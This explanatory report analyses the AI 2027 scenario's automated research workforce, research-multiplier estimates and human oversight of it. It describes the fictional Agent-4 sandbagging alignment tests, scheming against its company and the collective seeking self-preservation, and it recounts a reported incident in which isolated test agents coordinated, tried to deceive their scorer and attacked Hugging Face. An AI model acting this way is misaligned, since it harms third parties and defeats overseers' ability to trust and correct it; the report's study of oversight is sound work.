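# Human oversight of automated AI research in the AI 2027 scenario

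## What AI 2027 says happens inside the company

*AI 2027*, a forecast scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company builds AI models chiefly to speed up its own AI research, and it stays three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By September 2027 in the story, 300,000 copies of one model do most of that research. Methods advance as much each week as they would have in a year without AI, and the human staff can barely follow. The story therefore raises the question of whether people in that position can still oversee their own company's work.

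Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a rougher scenario that got many things wrong but anticipated American export controls on AI chips and the rise of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out in ordinary language before it answers. Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Larsen did AI safety research and founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was finishing his computer science degrees at Harvard. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the others' material as a story.

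AI 2027 was written one period at a time, from the months up to mid-2025 through to an ending. Its writers then scrapped that draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which players take the parts of companies and governments and act out a crisis) and on comments from more than 100 people. They aimed for accuracy, and they stress that they do not recommend what happens in the scenario.

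The title *AI 2027* suggests a firmer date than its authors held. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. He also said that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to work with, even if that hypothesis is improbable.

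AI 2027 places much more confidence in its forecast for 2025 and 2026 than in its forecast for 2027. The earlier forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027, AI begins to speed up AI research substantially, the effects compound, and AI 2027 says the year's events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than it describes. Most of the events relevant to oversight happen in 2027.

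### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

The plot of AI 2027 depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which the scenario measures with the AI R&D progress multiplier, or research multiplier for short. If OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it, the multiplier is 1.5. The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for turning computing power into capability, and it already allows for the time that experiments take to run. It leaves out the gains from using more computing power, which AI 2027 estimates at about half of ordinary AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

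The multiplier is also a relative speed. In AI 2027's example, ordinary research halves the cost of training a certain model every year, so with a multiplier of 100 the cost would halve every 3.65 days. The gains would level off after five to ten halvings, as they would have after five to ten years of human research.

In early 2026 OpenBrain's model is Agent-1, which solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but does badly at long tasks. The company trains it to follow the Spec, a written document of goals and rules for its models. Staff can see whether the model's behaviour fits the Spec, but they cannot look inside the model to check whether training has given it the intended goals. They cannot check this in any later model either.

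Agent-2 follows in January 2027. It is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. Research taste is skill at choosing what to study, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Every human researcher now manages a team of AIs. A month later, Chinese spies steal the model for DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. After that, anyone at OpenBrain who proposes slowing down has to answer the objection that China is close behind.

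Agent-3 arrives in March and is a superhuman coder. It codes as well as the best engineer in AI research, but faster and in many copies. One of the advances behind it is what AI 2027 calls neuralese, reasoning that a model passes to itself as long vectors of numbers. These vectors carry far more information than words, and people cannot read them. Research taste proves harder to train than coding, so OpenBrain keeps its engineers to direct the copies. Agent-4, the superhuman AI researcher, arrives in September. A single copy running at human speed is already better at AI research than any person.

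| Date in the scenario | Model | Copies | Thinking speed (human = 1) | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | not given | not given | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | not given | not given | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | not given | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | not given | not given | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | about 50 | about 50 |

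AI 2027 derives the copy counts from the computing power OpenBrain can spare to run its models, and the multipliers from a separate estimate of how much the copies' labour speeds up research. The two figures of 50 in the last row measure different things. Thinking speed is how fast one copy reasons, so a calendar week gives each copy of Agent-4 about a year of working time. The multiplier is how much faster OpenBrain's algorithms improve with the copies' help. In March, copies that think 30 times faster than people only quadruple the rate of algorithmic progress.

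By September the company also has a misaligned model. AI 2027 calls a model misaligned when it has not internalised the Spec in the right way, for instance when it follows the rules only as long as they serve some other goal. The scenario describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned. Agent-3 produces output that looks good to OpenBrain but is not always good. Agent-4, whose training rewarded success at hard tasks far more than honesty, works against the company and intends to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own goals. AI 2027 calls this account of the models' inner workings best-guess speculation and acknowledges that the field has no consensus on what goals such systems would have.

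Copies of Agent-3 testing Agent-4 find that adding random noise to it improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using its intelligence to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also repeatedly detect thoughts of deception and takeover. The evidence falls short of proof, but OpenBrain's alignment researchers write a memo about it. A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times* in October, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind. AI 2027 then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down.

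### How the forecast compares with events so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. With data up to July, they raised their preliminary figure to about 75%. Progress varied widely across the predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. The speed-up of AI research, the measure that matters most for oversight, was among those behind the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 so much that their estimate for the end of that year was close to their original one for the scenario's start.

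Kokotajlo now directs the AI Futures Project, which tracks progress towards an automated coder, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. This milestone is slightly weaker than the superhuman coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become slightly shorter again. Events were by then moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and the AI Futures Project calculated that a steady 75% would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, a few months behind the scenario's superhuman coder. It judged the scenario wrong about China's nationalised AI effort, which the scenario set in mid-2026.

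This picture changed in November. Four researchers from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic, as *Mother Jones* (2026) recounts in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* They concluded that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to derive an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, and they placed reality five months ahead of the scenario. Their 1.7 refers to AI progress as a whole, so it does not belong in the last column of the table above. The scenario's multiplier of 4 in March 2027 corresponds to a speed-up of roughly 2 on that broader measure.

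In the update, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

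That is a big change to base mainly on one report. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The forecasters' own model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model was badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues cannot firmly explain how the model could have been so far off. Their extrapolation methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

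Other writers are less sure of the 2027 date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that both the original scenario and the later forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do outside benchmarks. He relies largely on data from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents there completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The scenario's chart of coding ability shows AIs succeeding by March 2027 at 80% of software tasks that would take a skilled person years.

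Naam is more convincing about present ability, because five months is very little time to close a gap of that size. But OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks had doubled since March, which is hard to reconcile with the view that little is happening. The date when such a workforce might arrive is still uncertain. A later arrival would give people more time to prepare to oversee it, but wouldn't make the oversight problem much different.

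### Who knows, and what they have to do

In AI 2027, very few people are in a position to oversee the research, because from January 2027 OpenBrain confines full knowledge of its best model to a "silo". A footnote lists its members as 200 people from OpenBrain, 50 government officials and several spies. Of the OpenBrain staff, 140 work on making the models more capable, 25 handle security, monitoring and control, 15 prepare for dangerous capabilities, 10 work on alignment (the attempt to give the models the intended goals), and 10 are executives. The officials come from the White House (15), the Departments of Defense and Energy and the cybersecurity agency CISA (10 each), and the US AI Safety Institute (5).

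The alignment group does not grow with the AI workforce. In the autumn, the silo still has about ten people with at least a year's experience in alignment, while OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, or about 30,000 for each of those people.

Outsiders learn little about OpenBrain's work until late. In May, when the government requires security clearances, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some staff, including people who sympathise with AI safety and might talk to outsiders. Britain's AI safety institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain interprets "deployment" as release to customers, and it is not releasing its best models. The public gets a smaller version of Agent-3 in July. It first hears of Agent-4 through the October leak, when Agent-4 already runs much of the company's daily business and its cybersecurity.

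For the people inside the silo, oversight means knowing what the AI systems are doing, judging it, and correcting or stopping it in time. They need to know how many copies are running, how fast, and how the copies divide the work. They need to read what the copies produce, however much there is, and some of the reasoning behind it is in neuralese. They also need to judge whether a result is sound or only looks sound, and after September the system that produced it is a better researcher than they are. This work requires people who understand the research well enough to contribute to it, and there are fewer of them each month.

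People rely on AI monitors to check the AI work they cannot check themselves and to report back. A monitor has to be capable enough to notice a problem and honest enough to report it. Someone then has to decide whether to continue, early enough that stopping would still make a difference.

OpenBrain can succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at the next. The delegated checks on Agent-4 work tolerably well. Agent-3 picks up the warning signs, and the alignment researchers take them seriously enough to write their memo. But the signs are ambiguous, and the safety team wants Agent-4 out of use while they run more tests. If OpenBrain keeps the model running, it will make about four years' worth of algorithmic progress during one month of testing.

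## How many AI copies work there, and how they act as one organisation

The size and speed of OpenBrain's AI workforce depend on how many chips the company has, what share of them runs AI researchers, and whether it prefers more copies or faster ones. *AI 2027* gives the resulting figures in its story and the calculations in its supplements.

### From chips to copies

The *Takeoff Forecast* supplement (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that OpenBrain has about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2027. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. OpenBrain uses 5% of its total, or 500,000 H100-equivalents, to run AI researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is enough for 200,000 copies, each producing about 400 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, and 400 tokens are roughly 300 words. The scenario puts human thinking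 speed at ten words a second, so each copy thinks about 30 times as fast as a person.

That speed is an average. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect OpenBrain to have a few specialised chips that could run a smaller group of copies at up to 2,000 tokens a second, about 150 times human speed.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimates that OpenBrain uses 6% of its chips to run AI researchers throughout 2027. He keeps the share this low because running more copies would leave fewer chips for experiments, which use 14% of the total early in the year and 35% by the end. He describes the whole split as a best guess. OpenBrain's management decides the size of the workforce and could double it by moving another 6% of the company's chips from other uses.

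The count of 200,000 also covers only the copies that do research. Dean projects that in early 2027 OpenBrain will use 27% of its chips to generate training data and another 20% to serve customers, and both jobs consist largely of running AI models. Someone responsible for every copy in the company would probably have to keep track of several times that number.

The same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. For every token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which is 5 terabytes at the size Dean assumes for Agent-3. It also reads a stored record of the text each copy is working on. A chip that serves hundreds of copies together reads the parameters once for all of them, which saves a great deal of work, but each copy gets its next token more slowly.

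Dean gives an example with 1,000 chips of a type he expects OpenBrain to design for itself by 2027, each equivalent to 100 H100s. If every chip serves 440 copies, the company can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or three to four times human speed. It could instead spread the model over groups of ten chips and have each group serve only ten copies. Each copy would then run 30 times faster, at 1,350 tokens a second or about 100 times human speed, but the number of copies would fall by more than 99%, to 1,000.

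Dean guesses that OpenBrain would choose something in between. His figures still differ from the story's, as the table shows. The table converts his token rates into multiples of human speed, which the scenario puts at ten words a second.

| Period in 2027 | Copies in the story | Speed in the story (human = 1) | Copies in Dean's supplement | Speed in Dean's supplement (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
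| January–March | 200,000 | 30 | 300,000 | about 17 |
| April–June | 250,000 | not given | 400,000 | about 22 |
| July–September | 300,000 | about 50 | 500,000 | about 27 |
| October–December | not given | not given | 600,000 | about 32 |

Dean's workforce has more copies than the story's, running at lower speeds, but the total amount of thinking is similar. Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 6 million people thinking at once in March in the story and 5.2 million in Dean's table. For September, the totals are 15 million and 13.5 million. Dean's written summary is harder to reconcile with the story or the table, because it says OpenBrain runs about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of the year.

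These estimates show why an outsider could not work out how many copies a company runs from its chip count alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which explains how the research group estimates the computing power of real AI companies, also measures it in H100-equivalents, based on how many calculations a chip can theoretically do. The number of copies depends more on how fast the chips can read from memory and on the size of the model. Dean expects OpenBrain's best model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, which would let the same chips run more copies, faster ones, or both.

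### Where the figures disagree

*AI 2027* equates its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 with 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, or four Agent-3 copies per coder. But in a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that each superhuman coder has the equivalent of about eight copies running inside it, some of which may be smaller models that handle parts of the task. At that ratio, 200,000 copies would equal only 25,000 coders. They don't explain the difference in the footnote.

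A factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about chips and model size, but it affects whether Agent-3 meets the definition of a superhuman coder. Under the definition in *Takeoff Forecast*, a company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. OpenBrain could meet this definition with up to about 1,700 researchers if it ran 50,000 such agents, but only up to about 830 if it ran 25,000.

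Another footnote contains a larger error. It gives OpenBrain 100 million H100-equivalents by September, which is Dean's estimate for the entire world at the end of 2027. Dean's estimate for the leading company in the third quarter is about 12 million. The error doesn't affect the copy counts, but it does affect the footnote's calculation of how long Agent-4 takes to train. With 12 million H100-equivalents, the training run would take about three months on all of OpenBrain's chips, instead of three weeks on a large part of them.

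Even with these discrepancies, the September workforce is enormous. In one week, 300,000 copies thinking 50 times as fast as people do 15 million person-weeks of thinking, or about 290,000 person-years. Because the copies work around the clock, the total is about 1.3 million if a person-year is counted as 2,000 working hours. The 290,000 would fall to about 72,000 if four copies were still needed to match one top researcher, but *AI 2027* assumes that one copy of Agent-4 is already better than any human researcher. This labour speeds up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because the copies have to wait for experiments.

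### What turns the copies into an organisation

In the scenario, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 form what amounts to a company of their own rather than working as separate assistants. By June, they have subdivisions and managers. They run huge numbers of small experiments every day and report the results up the chain to the human researchers, who give high-level feedback.

This company can grow in a way a human one can't, because OpenBrain can copy its best engineer. Agent-3 also decides how much computing power to devote to each task, and it can start more copies when work is held up. The number of copies on a project can therefore change without any person's approval. *AI 2027* lists merging as another advantage over human companies but does not explain how copies would merge.

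The copies also share memories. Some memory banks last only for one task, while others serve all the copies a company uses, or all those doing one type of job, such as programming. Agent-3's long-term memory is as unreadable to people as its neuralese reasoning, so a copy can learn from another copy's work without either of them writing a message that a person could check.

The models have to learn to work in large groups. Large organisations of Agent-2 copies are not very effective, and in March 2027 large-scale coordination is still one of Agent-3's weaknesses. OpenBrain responds by training Agent-3 in teams. A typical exercise gives a copy a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research problems to solve with a thousand other copies. The more impressive the result, the higher the score. Agent-4's training uses entire virtual corporations of copies, mostly in simulations.

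This kind of training rewards whatever helps the group produce an impressive result. It could teach copies to share information and avoid repeating each other's work, but it could equally teach them to cover for each other's mistakes if the scoring doesn't detect that.

### Why the scenario treats Agent-4 as one actor

By September, when people in the silo say that "Agent-4" did or thinks something, they mean all the copies together. *AI 2027* uses the name the same way for the rest of the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this in a footnote, arguing that the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation and far less divided into factions.

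Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that an individual copy doesn't mind being shut down. OpenBrain constantly starts and stops copies during its research, and a copy that resisted would get in the way. The collective, however, does try to preserve itself and gain influence and resources. They compare it to companies, bureaucracies and charities, which do the same because survival helps them achieve their other aims and because those that neglect it tend to lose to competitors.

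If this is right, tests on single copies could miss the problem entirely. One copy might honestly tell a researcher that it doesn't object to being shut down, but that would reveal little about how the collective would respond to a plan to replace Agent-4. Learning that would require OpenBrain to study large groups of copies working together over long periods.

According to the same footnote, though, medium-sized subdivisions of the collective also try to preserve themselves and expand, which weakens the case for unity. Chips are scarce at OpenBrain, so one subdivision could expand at another's expense, and such rivalry commonly creates factions in human organisations. Identical parameters wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since copies in different subdivisions would do different work and could draw on different memories.

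Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the collective goes through about a decade of "history" in two months. At 50 times human speed, two months come to a little over eight years, which is plenty of time for ideas to spread through the collective and change. They use this history to help explain how Agent-4's goals drift away from what OpenBrain intended. But the same process could give parts of the collective different goals, and the scenario doesn't explain why the copies would all drift in the same direction. Shared memory and frequent retraining might keep their goals aligned with each other. It is reasonable to expect fewer factions than in a human company of that size, but the scenario assumes near-complete unity.

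Similarity also has a drawback, which *Takeoff Forecast* includes in its estimates. A human engineer who is stuck can ask a colleague with a different perspective, while copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, in what they call a wild guess, that this lack of diversity would reduce the research speed of a workforce of superhuman AI researchers to between 28% and 95% of what it would otherwise be. Shared blind spots would also weaken oversight, because a copy checking another copy's work could easily miss the same mistake.

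### What large groups of real agents have done

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is 15% of the scenario's workforce for March 2027. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all those decisions came from this platform, each agent made about 45 an hour on average.

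The comparison with OpenBrain is loose. A running agent may not be thinking at 30 times human speed, and it may be waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply. Anthropic's agents also work under human supervision. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company's model Claude does not yet operate fully autonomously in any area of research and development that Anthropic measured. A headcount also can't show whether 30,000 agents are doing separate jobs or working together as an organisation.

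An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides better evidence about organisation. Agents that the company had meant to keep apart began to work together and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

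OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat and found signs of other agents running in parallel. On the evening of 8 July one of them set up a message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had taken part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

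The early messages were mostly questions and requests for help, but the agents soon began to divide up the work. About ten hours after the board started, an agent with the same task as the board's founder joined. It became the founder's designated successor and the board's main coordinator. It reasoned that too many agents were duplicating each other's work, and that it should build a way to delegate instead of doing everything itself. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during the periods when it was active.

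Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled the records of 30 agents and found that nine of the agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for showing who owned a task, vetoing an action or telling others to stop.

In some respects this looks like an early version of the collective in *AI 2027*. The group acquired a manager that nobody at OpenAI had appointed, along with several layers of delegation. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. This fits the idea that individual copies care little about their own fate. However, some of those agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. The stuck agents also all stood to gain from a general way of fooling the scorer, so they had a reason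 to cooperate even without loyalty to the group. But one agent recognised the plan against Hugging Face as malicious and refused to join.

The group also wasted much of its effort. Within hours, the agents found a way to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and disqualify them, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer or hide what they had done. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this work made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began. As far as they could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect copies to share blind spots of this kind, although people who had read the same description of the test might have made the same mistake.

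OpenBrain's September workforce is 250 times as large as the group on the message board, and the scenario depends on it running an entire research programme while concealing a long-term aim. A few days of cooperation on one shared problem is weak evidence that a collective could do that. But the incident is evidence against the idea that large groups of agents are too disorganised to act together, because hundreds of them did so even though OpenAI had intended to isolate them.

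Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits to find out what the group had done. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts as well as the messages, far more than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, even though those agents were often unreliable. Some of the group's communication was missing from the data. OpenAI could count the agents it had launched, but it couldn't tell from that count that 1,200 of them had started working together.

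## Why the research multiplier reaches about fifty

In September 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain's AI copies do as much thinking as 15 million people, but its algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, because AI research depends on experiments. Researchers have plenty of ideas for training better models, but they can seldom tell which will work until they train a model and look at the result. Training takes chips, and OpenBrain's supply of chips grows at its normal rate no matter how many copies are thinking.

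A copy that thinks 30 times as fast as a person gets through a month of reasoning in a day, but the company's chips can still run only a day's worth of experiments in that time. Extra labour therefore helps mainly by getting more out of each experiment.

### The four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the multiplier at four milestones in their takeoff forecast. The first two are the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. The third is the superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. The fourth is artificial superintelligence, which has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

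| Milestone | Research multiplier | Time to the next milestone without AI | Median time to the next milestone with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

All these figures assume that the company gets no additional computing power for training. The four-year figure in the first row also leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher.

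Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder by asking what would change if coding took almost no time. They guess that coding would go about 100 times faster. People would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results, so the remaining benefit comes from using chips better.

Suppose a company gives its most valuable team 20% of its chips. Giving that team all the chips today might make it only 1.5 times faster, because they would sit idle while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team could go about five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that moving chips this way would speed up overall research by 1.5 to 3 times. They add factors of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 for wasting fewer runs and 1.1 to 1.5 for designing more elaborate experiments, then take off up to 20% for the copies'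 shared blind spots. The product is about 5.8, and they settle on 5, which they call just a guess. In the story, Agent-3 has a slightly lower multiplier of 4 in March.

### How 30 times the speed becomes 25 times the progress

The main calculation for the superhuman AI researcher starts with a simpler case, in which OpenBrain replaces every researcher with a digital copy of that person working 30 times as fast. With unlimited chips, research would also go 30 times as fast. But the chips available for each hour of work would fall to one-thirtieth of what they were. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this shortage would cut the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speed-up of about 7.

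They then add the other differences between these digital copies and a workforce of superhuman AI researchers.

| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 30 | 30 |
| Each hour of work has 1/30 of the chips | 0.22 | about 7 |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 | about 21 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | about 52 |
| The researchers are nearly all alike | about 0.5 | about 26 |

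Thirty times as many researchers bring only a threefold gain because they share the same chips. They can still design each experiment more carefully, stop it as soon as it has served its purpose, and work on theory that needs little computing power. The last factor, for the loss of diversity, is the middle of the wide range that Kokotajlo and Lifland give. Their 90% range for the final result is 8 to 139.

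The 22% figure is slightly too low. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a tenfold cut in chips would slow research to 40% of its pace, and they apply the same rate to a thirtyfold cut. Thirty is 10 to the power of 1.48, so the figure should be 0.4 to the power of 1.48, or about 26%. With this correction, the first step gives nearly 8 instead of 7, and the final multiplier rises from 26 to about 29.

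The choice of 40% matters much more. It comes from an informal Slack poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their chips. Their median answer was 60%, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered because researchers at leading companies depend more on computing power. The final multiplier would have been about 52 if they had kept the 60%, and about 10 if they had used the lowest answer, 20%.

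A larger Twitter poll with 185 responses asked about having ten times as many chips. The median respondent expected to work between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, towards the upper end of that range. This supports the idea that chips are only one of several limits on research, but it doesn't show how researchers would cope with a severe shortage.

The factor of 2.5 for skill also comes from a small survey. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that the first would make progress 6.25 times as fast. Since real companies already have some excellent researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, 2.5.

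Kokotajlo and Lifland's second estimate starts from a March 2024 survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The survey asked what would happen to AI progress if every colleague had 30 copies working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. They doubled this to get the effect on algorithms alone and multiplied by 2.5 to account for skill, which gave 24, with a range of 5 to 112.

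They also multiplied a list of separate benefits, as they had for the superhuman coder, and got 417. They thought this was too high, trusted the estimates of 26 and 24 more, and chose 25.

The closeness of the two lower estimates surprised Kokotajlo and Lifland, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both use the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. The five employees imagined copies of all their colleagues, who would be as varied as the present staff. Turning them all into copies of the best researcher would lose that variety, but the calculation makes no deduction for it. With the table's deduction, 24 would become about 12.

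The 417 also casts doubt on the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, which comes from the same kind of calculation. The five employees also estimated some individual benefits, which multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct answer of 5. If the list of benefits for the superhuman coder leads to an overestimate by the same factor, the coder's multiplier would be about 2.

The 25 is therefore a reasonable guess with little evidence behind it. The job of overseeing the research would differ greatly across the range of 8 to 139. Each week would bring about two months of algorithmic progress at the low end and more than two and a half years of it at the high end.

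### From 25 to 50

The multiplier of 50 for Agent-4 falls between the forecast's second and third milestones. The third milestone's 250 again comes from the survey of eight people, who thought that research taste alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as productive as a company of median ones. The third milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, is defined as two such jumps above the best human. 3.25 squared is about 10, and 10 times the second milestone's 25 is 250. For artificial superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by another 8, a factor they reduced to allow for diminishing returns.

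In the forecast, the multiplier grows exponentially between milestones, so equal amounts of progress multiply it by equal factors. Going from 25 to 250 is a tenfold rise, and since 2 is 10 to the power of 0.30, doubling from 25 to 50 takes 30% of the progress needed to reach 250. If the multiplier grew linearly, reaching 50 would take only 11%.

With median values, the first 30% would take human researchers nearly six years. At a multiplier that climbs from 25 to 50, it would take about two months, and the remaining 70% would take about seven weeks. The story moves a little faster, with a multiplier of 25 in August and 50 in September.

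The 19 years between those two milestones come from a simple model of diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the company has accumulated ten years' worth of research when its AI matches its median researcher, and that it needs five more years' worth to match its best, which increases total research by a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so total research must grow by that factor twice more, from 15 years' worth to almost 34, a difference of about 19 years.

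If the initial gap took ten years to cross instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years. The 80% range runs from 2.3 to 380 years, which shows how sensitive the result is to that first guess.

Professional forecasters from FutureSearch expected the multiplier to rise more slowly. The median estimates from three of them were 11.5 years of human research to close the gap and one year to close it with AI. Dividing one median by the other gives only a rough figure, but it suggests an average multiplier nearer 12 than 25.

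The multiplier measures research speed relative to a human-only company. That company would also slow down as the easy discoveries ran out, so 50 times its pace would be less than 50 times the pace of research in 2025. In the forecast, each milestone needs four or five times as much human work as the one before.

The multiplier also leaves out the half of ordinary progress that comes from more computing power. At a multiplier of 10, a year brings five years' worth of progress from better algorithms and half a year's worth from computing power, or 5.5 in all. A multiplier of 50 gives about 25 years' worth.

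### Whether labour can make up for scarce chips

One objection to such high multipliers relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a job that stay slow limit how much the whole job can speed up. If AI did 80% of the work instantly, the remaining 20% would take as long as before, so the whole job would go only five times as fast.

Steve Newman similarly argues in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* that AI would have to automate far more than 80% of AI research to speed it up fivefold, because progress also depends on chips and data. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, so a superhuman coder might not automate even 80% of their work. He acknowledges that AI could achieve that speedup another way, for example by choosing better experiments.

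Kokotajlo and Lifland centre their reply on that possibility. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If each experiment it chooses is worth ten ordinary ones, progress could become much more than twice as fast. This could happen even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, which under Amdahl's law seems to limit the speed-up to 2.

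This is a good answer, because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks and better researchers change the list. But the answer depends on research taste, and an AI can be a superhuman coder without much of it. Newman's objection is therefore stronger against the multiplier of 5 than against the later ones.

He works out one combination of improvements that would be enough to reach the story's highest multiplier, about 2,500. The AIs would choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each experiment on a twenty-fifth of the chips. Each improvement would be a remarkable achievement, and none comes simply from adding workers.

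*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far labour can substitute for computing power in AI research. It applies two economic models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and they give opposite answers. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are substitutes, so a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of leading AI models, they are complements, so each is of limited use without the other.

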